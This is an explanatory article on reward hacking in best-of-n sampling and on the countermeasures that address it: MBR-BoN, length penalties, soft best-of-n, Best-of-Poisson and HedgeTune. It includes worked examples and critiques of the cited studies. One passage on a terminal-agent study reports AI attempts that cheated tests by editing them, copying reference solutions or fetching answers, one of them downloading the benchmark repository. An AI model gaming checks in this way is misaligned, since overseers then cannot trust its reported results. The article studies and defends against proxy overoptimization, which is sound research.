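# Regularized and hedged best-of-n sampling against inference-time reward hacking

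## Why the highest-scoring sample can be a worse response

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better responses from a language model without retraining it. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a scoring model rates each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Developers use it to avoid unsafe or unhelpful answers, to pick a correct solution from many attempts, and to produce examples for further training. However, the score is only an estimate of quality. The more responses there are, the more likely it is that the scoring model badly overrates one of them, so past some point drawing more samples can make the returned response worse.

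The base model, which papers usually call the reference policy, is the language model that writes the candidate responses. The proxy reward is the score used to choose among them. It usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on many comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. The true reward is the quality that the proxy stands in for, such as correctness, helpfulness or safety. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap between the proxy and true rewards to scarce human-labelled data and to how hard it is to express a goal like safety as a number.

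For a given prompt, best-of-n works as follows:

1. Draw n responses independently from the base model.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each response.
3. Return the response with the highest proxy reward and discard the others.

With n = 1, best-of-n sampling is the same as sampling from the base model. Larger n requires n generations per prompt, but *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) lists several practical advantages. The method needs no training of the language model, it works on models that outsiders can only query, and when preferences change, only the reward model needs an update.

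Researchers cannot observe the true reward directly at the scale these experiments need. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the usual workaround, which replaces human annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model. Researchers use it to label pairs of responses, train proxy reward models on those labels, and track both scores as selection gets stronger. In the paper's experiments, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score was still being pushed up. Most later evidence comes from the same design, so "true reward" in an experiment usually means a better model's score rather than a human judgment.

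### The winner's curse

When several companies bid for an oil field based on their own estimates of its value, the company with the highest estimate wins. That company has probably overestimated, even if the estimates are right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Khalaf and colleagues apply it to best-of-n. Each proxy reward can be treated as the true reward plus an error. A response can rank first because it is good, because its error is large and positive, or both. The top response's error is therefore positive on average, even when errors across all responses average zero, and the expected overestimate grows with n.

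A proxy can overestimate quality without making the selected responses worse. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, expected quality still rises with the score, but by less than the score does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simpler case: a proxy that is too high by the same constant everywhere ranks responses perfectly, so using it for best-of-n does no harm. For true quality to fall as n grows, the errors have to be concentrated among the highest scores, so that in that range a higher score goes with a worse response.

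Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show one way this can happen. They look at problems with checkable answers and treat best-of-n as a contest between the top-scoring correct response and the top-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect responses one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution sits near μ + σ√(2 log n). The mean contributes a fixed amount, while the contribution of the spread keeps growing with n. If correct responses score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w) but incorrect ones vary more (σ_w > σ_c), correct responses tend to win at small n and incorrect ones at large n. Setting the two maxima equal gives the crossover:

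n* ≈ exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

The crossover is very sensitive to the spreads. With a gap of 1 between the means, it is near n = 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and near n = 260 if they differ by 0.3. The formula is a leading-order approximation, so it gives the rough scale of the crossover, not the exact best n.

Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a generating model, in mathematics and programming. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had larger variance. This pattern can make the highest-scoring sample a worse response, and it seems to be common. As the number of samples grew, accuracy under best-of-n kept improving in some settings and levelled off or declined in others.

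### Two formulas for the strength of selection

Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable, so theoretical work usually converts them to percentiles. A response with percentile u = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the base model would write for that prompt. If there are no ties, the percentile of a random response is uniform between 0 and 1, and the percentile of the best-of-n response is the largest of n uniform draws.

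The selected response's reward percentile is below u only if all n sampled percentiles are, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the selected percentile, n·u^(n−1). Its mean is n/(n+1), which is about 0.91 at n = 10 and 0.99 at n = 100. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that n/(n+1) is also an upper bound on the win rate over the base model, provided that the same reward is used to select and judge responses.

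The density also explains why a small region of bad scores matters so much. The expected true reward is the average true reward at each percentile, weighted by n·u^(n−1), and as n grows nearly all the weight moves to the top percentiles. The chance that the selected response comes from the top 5% of proxy scores is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% at n = 10 and 92% at n = 50. To test this case, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy agree exactly with the true reward except among the top scores, where they reversed the relationship. With only the top 5% reversed, a well-tuned softer selection rule achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards.

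Khalaf and colleagues list four possible outcomes for the true reward: it can improve throughout, improve and then fall, fall and then improve, or fall from the start. Yano and colleagues find the same four patterns in their contest between correct and incorrect responses.

The other formula concerns how far selection moves the responses away from the base model. The usual measure is the KL divergence. Take a returned response, divide the probability that best-of-n returns it by the probability that the base model writes it, take the natural logarithm, and average over returned responses. The result is zero when selection changes nothing. In terms of percentiles the ratio is n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u under best-of-n is −1/n, so the divergence comes out as

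log n − (n−1)/n

which is about 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 3.62 at n = 100. Growth is slow because it is logarithmic: ten times as many samples adds only a little over two nats.

This expression is an upper bound on the divergence, though many earlier papers treated it as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved the bound and showed that the true value can be far lower. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one scoring higher than the other. Best-of-n returns the higher-scoring output with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to exact when each response is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, which is plausible for long free-form answers but much less so for short ones. Youssef Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language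 Models* (2024) gives the same bound and similar bounds for other measures of divergence.

### When plain best-of-n declines

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for research on learning from feedback, is an early example with noisy preference labels. It prompts language models to act as annotators and flips 25% of their preferences at random to imitate human inconsistency. With that noise, the simulator reproduced the over-optimization that occurs with human labels. According to Jinnai and colleagues, best-of-n in those experiments got worse beyond n = 16. The noise seems to have mattered. A single GPT-4 annotator agreed with people about as often as people agree with each other (65% against 66%), but it did not capture their variability, and over-optimization differed.

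Jinnai and colleagues also produced a decline, by limiting the proxy's training data. They trained proxy reward models of about one billion parameters on the first 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 entries of a preference dataset, and used a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on all 9,600 entries as the gold standard. Performance fell beyond n = 32. The proxies were poor, with an average rank correlation with the gold model of 0.19 when trained on 1,000 entries and 0.36 when trained on 4,000. The figures of 16 and 32 come from experiments with small and now old models, and there is little reason to expect the same numbers in other set-ups.

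Newer work supports the link to training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the gain in true reward a proxy can deliver grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the maximum distance, in nats, that selection may move from the base model. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this law explained 97–99% of the variation. Once K passes the scale of log M, the proxy has no more information to guide selection, and selecting further risks over-optimizing it. Since K for best-of-n is close to log n, a proxy with more training data supports a larger n.

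In contrast, *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) found that selection improved results, at least for small n. The study tested two agents on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. At every turn, one language model proposed n = 4 or n = 8 possible actions, a stronger one picked the most promising, and the agent carried out only that action. The pass rate of the weaker agent, Qwen3.6, rose from 47.5% to 52.8% at n = 4 and 55.2% at n = 8. The stronger agent, K2-Horizon, rose from 73.3% to 77.9% at n = 4 and 76.7% at n = 8.

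Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the selecting model had favoured shortcuts. A judge model flagged 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking, 0.9% of those without selection and 0.7% of those with it, and no setting differed significantly from its baseline. Here "reward hacking" means cheating the task's tests by editing them, copying the reference solution, or fetching the answer from the internet. In one flagged attempt, the selecting model itself chose to download the benchmark's repository because the expected answer was probably in it. In the best-of-n literature, the term instead means that true reward falls as stronger selection raises the proxy, which can happen without cheating. The rise in pass rates is therefore the more relevant result, since passing the tests is fairly close to the true reward. It is good evidence that a capable selector choosing among eight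 options can help, but much weaker evidence about a fixed reward model choosing among hundreds.

### Why not just draw fewer samples?

Lowering n reduces the damage because it keeps selection away from the extreme top of the proxy's range and lowers the KL bound. But it also reduces the chance of sampling a good response. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, the probability of getting at least one correct solution is 34% with 8 samples and 96% with 64, and no selection rule can return a solution that wasn't sampled. Bhandari and colleagues found that n = 2 did about as well as no selection at all, and under the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, staying well below the budget that the data supports misses possible improvement. A single low n also applies to every prompt, including those where the proxy is accurate and a larger search would have been safe.

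The alternative is to keep a large pool of candidates but change how the system chooses from it, so that the result stays closer to the base model. "Close" can mean two things, and which one a rule uses affects what it protects against.

Returned responses can stay close to the base model in two ways. First, each response can be typical, meaning that it resembles the other responses the base model gives to the same prompt. Jinnai and colleagues measure this by a candidate's average similarity to all n samples, and their rule, MBR-BoN, adds that average to the proxy reward. Second, the whole distribution of returned responses can stay near the base model's distribution, as measured by KL divergence. Soft best-of-n, which picks at random with a preference for higher scores, addresses this second kind of closeness.

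A selection rule can return typical responses without preserving the base model's distribution, or preserve the distribution without always returning typical responses. Suppose the base model recommends one treatment in 60% of its responses and another in 40%. A rule that always returns the most typical response will recommend the first treatment every time. Each answer is typical, but the distribution has changed from 60/40 to 100/0. Drawing one response at random preserves the distribution exactly but occasionally returns a strange response.

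Neither kind of closeness guarantees quality. Wahi points out that a proxy's errors may lie close to the base model's usual behaviour, where selection can reach them with little movement. In the two-output model of Beirami and colleagues, if the proxy scores the worse output higher, best-of-n with n = 10 returns that output 1,023 times out of 1,024, even though the KL divergence is less than 0.7 nats.

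## Choosing a high-scoring response that resembles the other samples

When developers train a language model on a reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by β, which sets how much it counts against the reward. Jinnai and colleagues tried to restrain best-of-n by applying the same penalty when choosing among the samples, but it barely helped, so they built MBR-BoN around similarity instead.

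### The KL penalty on a single response

Best-of-n returns one response, so the choice of a response y amounts to a distribution with all its probability on y. Let π(y) be the probability that the base model writes y. The KL divergence is then log(1/π(y)), or −log π(y), and the rule is to maximize

R(y) + β log π(y)

where R(y) is the proxy reward. With β = 0 this is plain best-of-n. As β grows, the rule ends up returning whichever sample the base model finds most probable, regardless of its score.

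This penalty favours short text because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments the model writes one at a time), so each additional token can only lower it. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of −0.85 to −0.92 between a response's length and its probability on three datasets. Probability was also a poor guide to quality, as its correlations with the gold reward were −0.22, 0.09 and −0.10.

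The penalty also treats paraphrases as unrelated. "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" are different strings, so the penalty on one ignores the probability of the other. A sensible answer that the model could phrase in many ways may be improbable in each phrasing. The divergence is also large and erratic. For one question about Broadway actors, Jinnai and colleagues found that it ranged from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses.

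When Ichihara and colleagues tuned this rule for 15 combinations of dataset and proxy, the best β was always 0.0001, the smallest value they tried and so the weakest penalty. The rule still lost badly to best-of-n in some settings, with a win rate as low as 13.9%. If divergences in the thousands are typical, even β = 0.0001 shifts scores by tenths of a point, which could easily reorder the responses when the proxy's scores span a narrow range.

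Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, show that adding the log-probability term to a KL-regularized objective is equivalent to changing the base model's temperature, so a positive weight makes likely responses likelier. Because the candidates are sampled from the base model, likely responses already appear more often among them, and the log-probability term counts that preference a second time.

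Combining the model's log-probabilities with a proxy score can still be useful when each answer has only one wording. Wang and colleagues tested a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Sampling from the model gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking the most likely letter gave 66.1%. They combined the model's log-probabilities with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could adjust, fitting the two weights on 200 examples. The combination generally beat both the model and the proxy alone. For longer answers to mathematics problems, they divided each log-probability by the number of tokens to avoid a bias toward shorter answers.

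### Average similarity as a penalty

In detail, MBR-BoN works as follows:

1. Draw and score n responses, as in best-of-n.
2. Convert each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and compute the cosine similarity U(y, y′) of every pair. Identical responses have similarity 1.
3. Average each candidate's similarity to all n samples, itself included.
4. Return the candidate with the highest value of R(y) + β × average similarity.

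With β = 0, the rule is plain best-of-n. As β → ∞, it becomes minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which does not use the proxy and returns the most central sample.

Jinnai and colleagues proved that this average is a penalty on the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability around. Moving probability from y to y′ costs the amount moved times the dissimilarity of the two responses, C(y, y′). The proof is short because there is only one possible way to move it:

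- The chosen response y holds all the probability at the start.
- The target is the set of samples, each with probability 1/n.
- The only option is therefore to send 1/n from y to each sample, at a total cost equal to the average of C(y, y′) over the samples.

If C = 1 − U, the Wasserstein distance is 1 minus the average similarity. Subtracting β times this distance from the reward gives the same ranking as adding β times the average similarity, because the two scores differ only by the constant β. The distance is computed from the n samples, so when n is small it is only a rough estimate of the distance to the base model.

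Jinnai and colleagues also checked the penalty empirically by reducing the embeddings of 128 responses per prompt to ten principal components and measuring how far each response lay from the centre. The correlation between that distance and average similarity was −0.85, against 0.08 for log-probability. The −0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks because both quantities come from the same embeddings, but the 0.08 does show that probability is a poor guide to whether a response is typical in meaning.

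*Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) tested rules that select a response without a reward model. With 40 samples from Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school mathematics problems, selecting by likelihood gave 42.8% accuracy, and averaging the likelihood over tokens gave 43.0%. Selecting the most central sample gave 90.0%, about the same as a majority vote over final answers (90.2%). A variant based on cosine similarity gave only 76.1%, so the choice of similarity measure matters a lot.

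### A worked example with four candidates

Suppose the base model writes four responses. A, B and C resemble each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 between A and B, 0.9 between A and C, and 0.8 between B and C. D has a similarity of only 0.3 to each of the others, but it has the highest proxy reward. A's average similarity is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/4 = 0.775. The table gives the averages for all four and the total score at several values of β.

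| Response | Proxy reward | Average similarity | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.99 | 1.38 | **4.48** |
| B | 0.70 | 0.750 | 1.08 | **1.45** | 4.45 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.750 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 4.30 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.475 | **1.14** | 1.38 | 3.28 |

D's reward is 0.20 higher than B's, but its similarity is 0.275 lower, so B overtakes D at β = 0.20/0.275 ≈ 0.73. A overtakes B at β = 0.10/0.025 = 4. C is never selected because B has the same similarity and a higher reward.

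If the proxy has overrated D, any β above 0.73 fixes the mistake. But the calculation doesn't depend on whether D is actually bad, so the rule would also reject D if it were the only correct solution to a hard problem and the other three shared an error. MBR-BoN therefore relies on the assumption that unusual responses with high scores are more often overrated than actually good, which seems least reliable on problems that the base model usually gets wrong.

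The crossover points also depend on the proxy's units. If the rewards were ten times larger, D would be selected for β up to about 7.3. A value of β tuned for one reward model is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

A related rule, for problems with a definite final answer, uses agreement on that answer instead of similarity between responses. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes reward-weighted self-consistency, which standardizes the proxy rewards for each prompt and gives each response a weight of exp(λ × standardized reward). It sums the weights for each distinct answer, picks the answer with the largest total, and returns the highest-scoring response that gives it. At λ = 0 this is a majority vote, and as λ → ∞ it becomes best-of-n. If A, B and C above shared one answer and D gave another, the rule would return B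 at λ = 0.5 and D at λ = 1. Standardizing makes the rule independent of the proxy reward's units, but the rule can still choose a common wrong answer over a correct one that appears only once.

### Tests of MBR-BoN

Jinnai and colleagues ran their main tests with Mistral-7B and up to 128 samples per prompt. They took prompts from AlpacaFarm (general instructions) and from the Helpfulness and Harmlessness parts of a preference dataset that Anthropic published. They used three fairly weak reward models, SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST, as proxies. On AlpacaFarm, the proxies' rank correlations with the gold model, Eurus-RM-7B, were 0.32, 0.39 and 0.40, respectively.

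MBR-BoN achieved a higher gold score than both best-of-n and MBR decoding in most settings, but a lower proxy reward than best-of-n, as expected if the penalty reduces reward hacking. The main exception was when the proxy was already good. SHP-Large and SHP-XL have a correlation of 0.66, and when one was the proxy and the other the gold model, the best β was close to zero and MBR-BoN had little or no advantage.

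The tuned β ranged from 0.05 to 20. For OASST it was 20 on all three datasets, which was the largest value available, so the real optimum may be higher. Tuning requires gold scores for some prompts, but Jinnai and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough to beat best-of-n and get close to the best β. Trying a new β takes little compute because the samples, rewards and similarities can be reused.

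The number of similarities grows with the square of n. For 128 samples there are 8,128 distinct pairs, but comparing embeddings is fast. On an NVIDIA T4, an older graphics card, generating the samples took 134 seconds, scoring them took 0.1 seconds, and computing the similarities took 2 seconds. The quadratic growth would matter more with thousands of samples, or with a similarity measure that runs a neural network on every pair.

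Jinnai and colleagues also used MBR-BoN to select training data for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The rejected response in each pair had the lowest proxy reward. Models trained with MBR-BoN's choice as the preferred response outperformed models trained with best-of-n's choice, according to both Eurus and GPT-4o. No humans judged the outputs in any of these experiments.

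### Why a penalty might protect against reward errors

Ichihara and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for these penalties. Suppose the true reward is R(y) − e(y), where R(y) is the proxy reward and e(y) is the amount by which it overrates y. Nobody knows e, so one cautious approach is to assume that an adversary picks the errors, within some limits, to make the chosen policy's true reward as low as possible. Adapting an earlier theorem from reinforcement learning, they show that maximizing the proxy reward minus a penalty is the same as maximizing the true reward in this worst case. The type of penalty determines which errors the adversary can pick.

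For the KL penalty, the errors must satisfy Σ π(y) exp(e(y)/β) ≤ 1, where the sum runs over responses, so e(y) can't exceed β log(1/π(y)). The proxy can greatly overestimate responses that the base model almost never writes, but it can't overestimate common ones by much. The KL penalty on a single response equals this bound, so the rule deducts the largest overestimate that the assumption allows.

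The Wasserstein penalty assumes instead that the proxy makes similar errors on similar responses, so that two responses' errors differ by at most β × C(y, y′). The rule deducts from each candidate's score the largest amount by which its error could exceed the samples' average error. In the example above with β = 1, the deduction is 0.525 for D and 0.25 for B. This leaves D with 0.375 and B with 0.45, so B wins.

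This assumption seems more reasonable than the one behind the KL penalty, since a reward model that overrates one flattering answer probably overrates its paraphrases too. However, the proof requires distances that obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Cosine distance doesn't always obey it, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the similarity measure in the experiments. For example, with embeddings at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, the direct distance between the outer two is 1, but going through the middle one takes two steps of only 0.29 each. Ichihara and colleagues also didn't check whether real proxy errors fall within the assumed limits, and they note that planning for the worst case is too conservative when the proxy is good.

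Their theorems concern rules that may return a distribution over candidates, so they also built stochastic versions of both penalties. Each computes the best distribution under its penalty and samples the response from it. The stochastic KL rule, for instance, gives each candidate a probability proportional to π(y) exp(R(y)/β).

### Win rates against best-of-n

Ichihara and colleagues compared all these rules with best-of-n, again using Mistral-7B, 128 samples and Eurus as the gold model. They added two proxies, PairRM and the much stronger RM-Mistral-7B, and a new rule that penalizes short responses. Each cell in the table below gives the lowest and highest win rates, in percent, across the five proxies.

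| Rule | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBR-BoN | 49.0–50.7 | 49.9–62.2 | 49.9–52.5 |
| Length rule | 50.1–52.0 | 50.0–54.8 | 49.9–52.7 |
| Stochastic Wasserstein | 49.5–50.6 | 49.7–51.2 | 49.5–50.4 |
| KL penalty | 26.2–50.0 | 40.4–50.0 | 13.9–50.0 |
| MBR decoding | 13.0–42.8 | 14.8–57.4 | 6.1–41.4 |
| Random choice | 3.0–30.3 | 7.1–52.7 | 0.8–23.7 |
| Stochastic KL | 4.7–28.0 | 5.5–42.3 | 1.4–24.3 |

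On AlpacaFarm, MBR-BoN was nearly tied with best-of-n. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% can be as high as 1.8 percentage points, so a result of 50.7% is not evidence of an improvement. A win rate also measures only how often one response beats another, not by how much, so it could fail to reflect the benefit of a rule that avoids a few very bad responses.

The 62.2% on Harmlessness is far outside the noise, but it came from an unusual case in which the proxy, SHP-Large, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the gold model. There, a randomly picked sample beat best-of-n 52.7% of the time, and MBR decoding, which ignores the proxy, beat it 57.4% of the time. Much of MBR-BoN's gain therefore came from relying less on a nearly useless score. Still, MBR-BoN did better than MBR decoding, so the proxy apparently contained some information once the rule had screened out unusual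 responses. At the other extreme, RM-Mistral-7B correlated with Eurus at 0.60 to 0.75, and MBR-BoN scored 49.9% on all three datasets.

Despite its guarantee, the stochastic KL rule did worse than random choice in 10 of the 15 settings, and its lowest win rate was 1.4%. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the real reward errors may have exceeded the theoretical limits, and that the base model's probabilities were too weakly related to quality. Double counting may also have contributed, because the candidates already come from the base model and the formula π(y) exp(R(y)/β) weights them by its probability again. Wang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting one unit of the base model's log-probability from their selection weights.

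Neither explanation fully accounts for the numbers. As β approaches zero, the stochastic KL rule should almost always return the response with the highest proxy reward, which would give a win rate near 50%. The tested values went as low as 0.0001, yet the tuned β was 20 in 11 of the 15 settings. There may be a mistake in the implementation or the tuning, so the 1.4% is weak evidence against stochastic selection in general.

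### Why a simple length rule did about as well

The length rule returns the response with the highest value of

R(y) − β/|y|

where |y| is the number of tokens. It needs no embeddings and no probabilities. With β = 20, a 10-token response loses 2 points, a 100-token response loses 0.2, and a 200-token response loses 0.1. The rule thus mostly discourages very short answers and hardly distinguishes between long ones.

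Ichihara and colleagues derive this regularizer by rewarding distance from an artificial distribution that favours short text. It is a different kind of regularizer because it doesn't keep the response close to the base model. Yet it matched or beat best-of-n in 14 of 15 settings and scored 49.9% in the other. MBR-BoN clearly outperformed it only on Harmlessness with the two SHP proxies.

One possible explanation is that both rules reject the same bad candidates. If a reward model overrates a curt reply and most of the other samples are full paragraphs, that reply is both short and unlike the rest. In that case, length would approximate typicality with less computation.

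The length rule may have done well because the gold model, Eurus, gives longer answers higher scores. In their Appendix G, Ichihara and colleagues report the correlation between length and gold reward. Over all samples it was weak, between 0.07 and 0.11. Among the five responses that OASST scored highest, it rose to between 0.24 and 0.28, and for RM-Mistral-7B on Harmlessness it reached 0.37. Eurus therefore tended to score the longer of the competing candidates higher, so a rule that favours length would do well whether or not the longer answers were better. However, the length rule's biggest wins, 54.8% and 54.2%, came with the SHP proxies on Harmlessness, where the correlations were only about 0.10 to 0.13.

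Outside evidence makes the bias more plausible. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) examined ten leading reward models and found a strong length bias in eight, including Eurus-RM-7B. They asked the same language models to answer normally, concisely or in detail, and measured how much the win rates changed. Even after a standard length penalty, Eurus had the highest sensitivity of the eight at 37.8%, while the others ranged from 12.1% to 23.4%. The penalty had little effect on Eurus because it was too small relative to the scale of its scores. A regression-based correction reduced Eurus's sensitivity to 11.8%.

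The behaviour of the OASST proxy supports the same conclusion. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. OASST performed at chance when the solutions were of similar length, but often chose the correct one after a language model had padded it from about 171 words to 477. This proxy therefore already rewards verbosity, at least in mathematics. If favouring longer responses still further raises the gold score, the gold model may well reward length even more than the proxy does. Scoring by human judges, or by a gold model corrected for length, could settle how much of the length rule's success is real.

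The rule may also behave differently with current reward models. Fein and colleagues found that several newer ones are biased toward short responses and sometimes prefer a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one, apparently because their developers overcorrected for the earlier bias toward length. Penalizing short responses might help offset this, but the penalty β/|y| is tiny for answers of several hundred words unless β is very large. A β tuned on OASST or SHP gives little guidance for these models.

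## Choosing how strongly to trust the score

MBR-BoN and the length rule adjust the proxy reward and then return the top candidate. Khalaf and colleagues leave the proxy reward unchanged and adjust how strongly the system maximizes it, which they call hedging. The less reliable the score, the more weakly selection should favour high-scoring responses. Hedging needs no similarity measure or response probabilities, but finding the right strength requires measurements of the true reward.

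### Three controls

The simplest control is n itself. It is coarse when n is small, since going from n = 1 to n = 2 raises the KL divergence from 0 to 0.19 nats. It also ties the strength of selection to the size of the pool.

Soft best-of-n separates the two by drawing n candidates and picking one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). At λ = 0 all candidates are equally likely, which is equivalent to sampling once from the base model. As λ → ∞ the rule becomes best-of-n. The four candidates in the MBR-BoN example have proxy rewards of 0.60, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.90. At λ = 5, soft best-of-n returns D 57% of the time and B 21% of the time, and at λ = 20 it returns D 98% of the time. D is the most likely choice at every positive λ because the rule doesn't account for how unusual D is. If D is overrated, soft selection helps only by returning it less often than best-of-n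 would.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduced Best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the number of samples. It draws 1 + k responses, where k comes from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The average number of samples is μ + 1, and μ can take any non-negative value. The selected percentile is below u only if every draw is. That has probability u for the guaranteed draw and e^(−μ(1−u)) for the random number of others. Differentiating the product gives the density of the selected percentile:

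(1 + μu) · e^(μ(u−1))

Best-of-Poisson is very close to the theoretical optimum. For a given KL divergence from the base model, expected proxy reward is highest when each response y has probability proportional to π(y) exp(λR(y)), but computing this distribution exactly would mean summing over every possible response. Khalaf and colleagues checked numerically, using percentiles as the rewards, that Best-of-Poisson achieves the same expected proxy reward as the optimum with at most 0.007 nats of extra divergence.

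But plain best-of-n is nearly as efficient. Its extra divergence, by the same calculation, is about 0.023 nats in the worst case, n = 3, and shrinks quickly as n grows. So the main practical benefit of Best-of-Poisson is that μ varies continuously.

Best-of-Poisson also can't beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n on true reward. Its expected true reward is a weighted average of best-of-n's expected true rewards at n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an average can't exceed its largest term.

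### The hacking threshold

The hacking threshold is the value of n, λ or μ beyond which the expected true reward declines. For an artificial example, suppose a response at proxy percentile u (as a fraction) has true reward u − u¹⁰⁰. The second term is negligible for most responses, so the true reward rises with the percentile until about the 95th. It then drops to 0.62 at the 99th percentile and to 0 at the top.

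Under best-of-n, the percentile density n·u^(n−1) gives uᵏ an average of n/(n+k). The expected true reward is therefore

n/(n+1) − n/(n+100) = 99n / ((n+1)(n+100))

which is 0.49 at n = 1, peaks at 0.82 at n = 10, and is back to 0.49 at n = 100. The hacking threshold is n = 10. Between n = 10 and n = 100 the average proxy percentile rises from 0.91 to 0.99, so a developer who monitored only the proxy would think that selection was still improving.

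The other two controls do about as well at their best. Best-of-Poisson achieves 0.81 with an average of 10 samples, and so does soft best-of-n with a very large pool and λ ≈ 11, where λ multiplies the percentile. In this example, soft selection is also safer at large n, because it stays at 0.81 as the pool grows, while plain best-of-n falls to 0.09 at n = 1,000.

### How many turning points can there be?

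Theorem 1 of Khalaf and colleagues covers any rule with one strength parameter θ that meets two conditions:

- Raising θ shifts probability toward higher percentiles. More exactly, for any two settings, the ratio of the stronger setting's density to the weaker one's increases with u.
- The derivative of the log-density with respect to θ also increases with u. For best-of-n this derivative is 1/n + ln u.

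The true reward only has to be bounded. Under the theorem, the expected true reward then either moves in one direction as θ increases or changes direction exactly once. Best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson meet both conditions, but Khalaf and colleagues note that the guarantee does not extend to soft best-of-n.

They describe the rise and fall of the true reward as inevitable, but the theorem doesn't imply that every proxy gets hacked. A proxy that ranks responses in the right order can only help. According to their analysis, the outcome depends on how the true reward changes at the two ends of the percentile scale:

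| True reward at the lowest percentiles | True reward at the highest percentiles | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Improvement throughout |
| Rising | Falling | Improvement, then decline (reward hacking) |
| Falling | Rising | Decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") |
| Falling | Falling | Decline from the start |

The theorem is too strong as stated, though, and a small change turns the example into a counterexample. Let the true reward be u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which stays between 0 and 1. Its expected value under best-of-n is n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + n/(n+100).

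| n | Average proxy percentile | Expected true reward, u − u¹⁰⁰ | Expected true reward, u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 26 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

In the last column, the expected true reward rises until n = 4, falls until n = 26, and then rises again. The four-way classification would label this case "improvement throughout", even though it has two turning points. The mistake is in the final step of the proof, which applies a classical result about sign changes to a function that varies with θ, although the result requires a fixed function.

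A weaker version does hold. If the true reward has at most one turning point as the percentile increases, then the expected true reward under best-of-n has at most one as n increases. The condition holds for u − u¹⁰⁰ and probably for many real proxies. It would fail for a proxy that overrates a band of mediocre responses but ranks the best ones correctly.

### HedgeTune

HedgeTune is the procedure that Khalaf and colleagues propose for finding the threshold. A developer runs it once, before deployment:

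1. Sample responses to a set of prompts and record the proxy reward and the true reward of each.
2. Convert the proxy rewards to percentiles.
3. Find the value of n, λ or μ at which a small increase in selection strength would leave the expected true reward unchanged, using a standard root-finding method such as bisection.
4. For best-of-n, round the answer to a whole number.

If r(u) is the true reward at percentile u, the condition for best-of-n is

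∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 10 that percentile is 0.905, so slightly increasing n shifts weight from responses below it to those above it. At the hacking threshold, the resulting gain and loss in true reward cancel. Best-of-Poisson has a similar condition with its own density.

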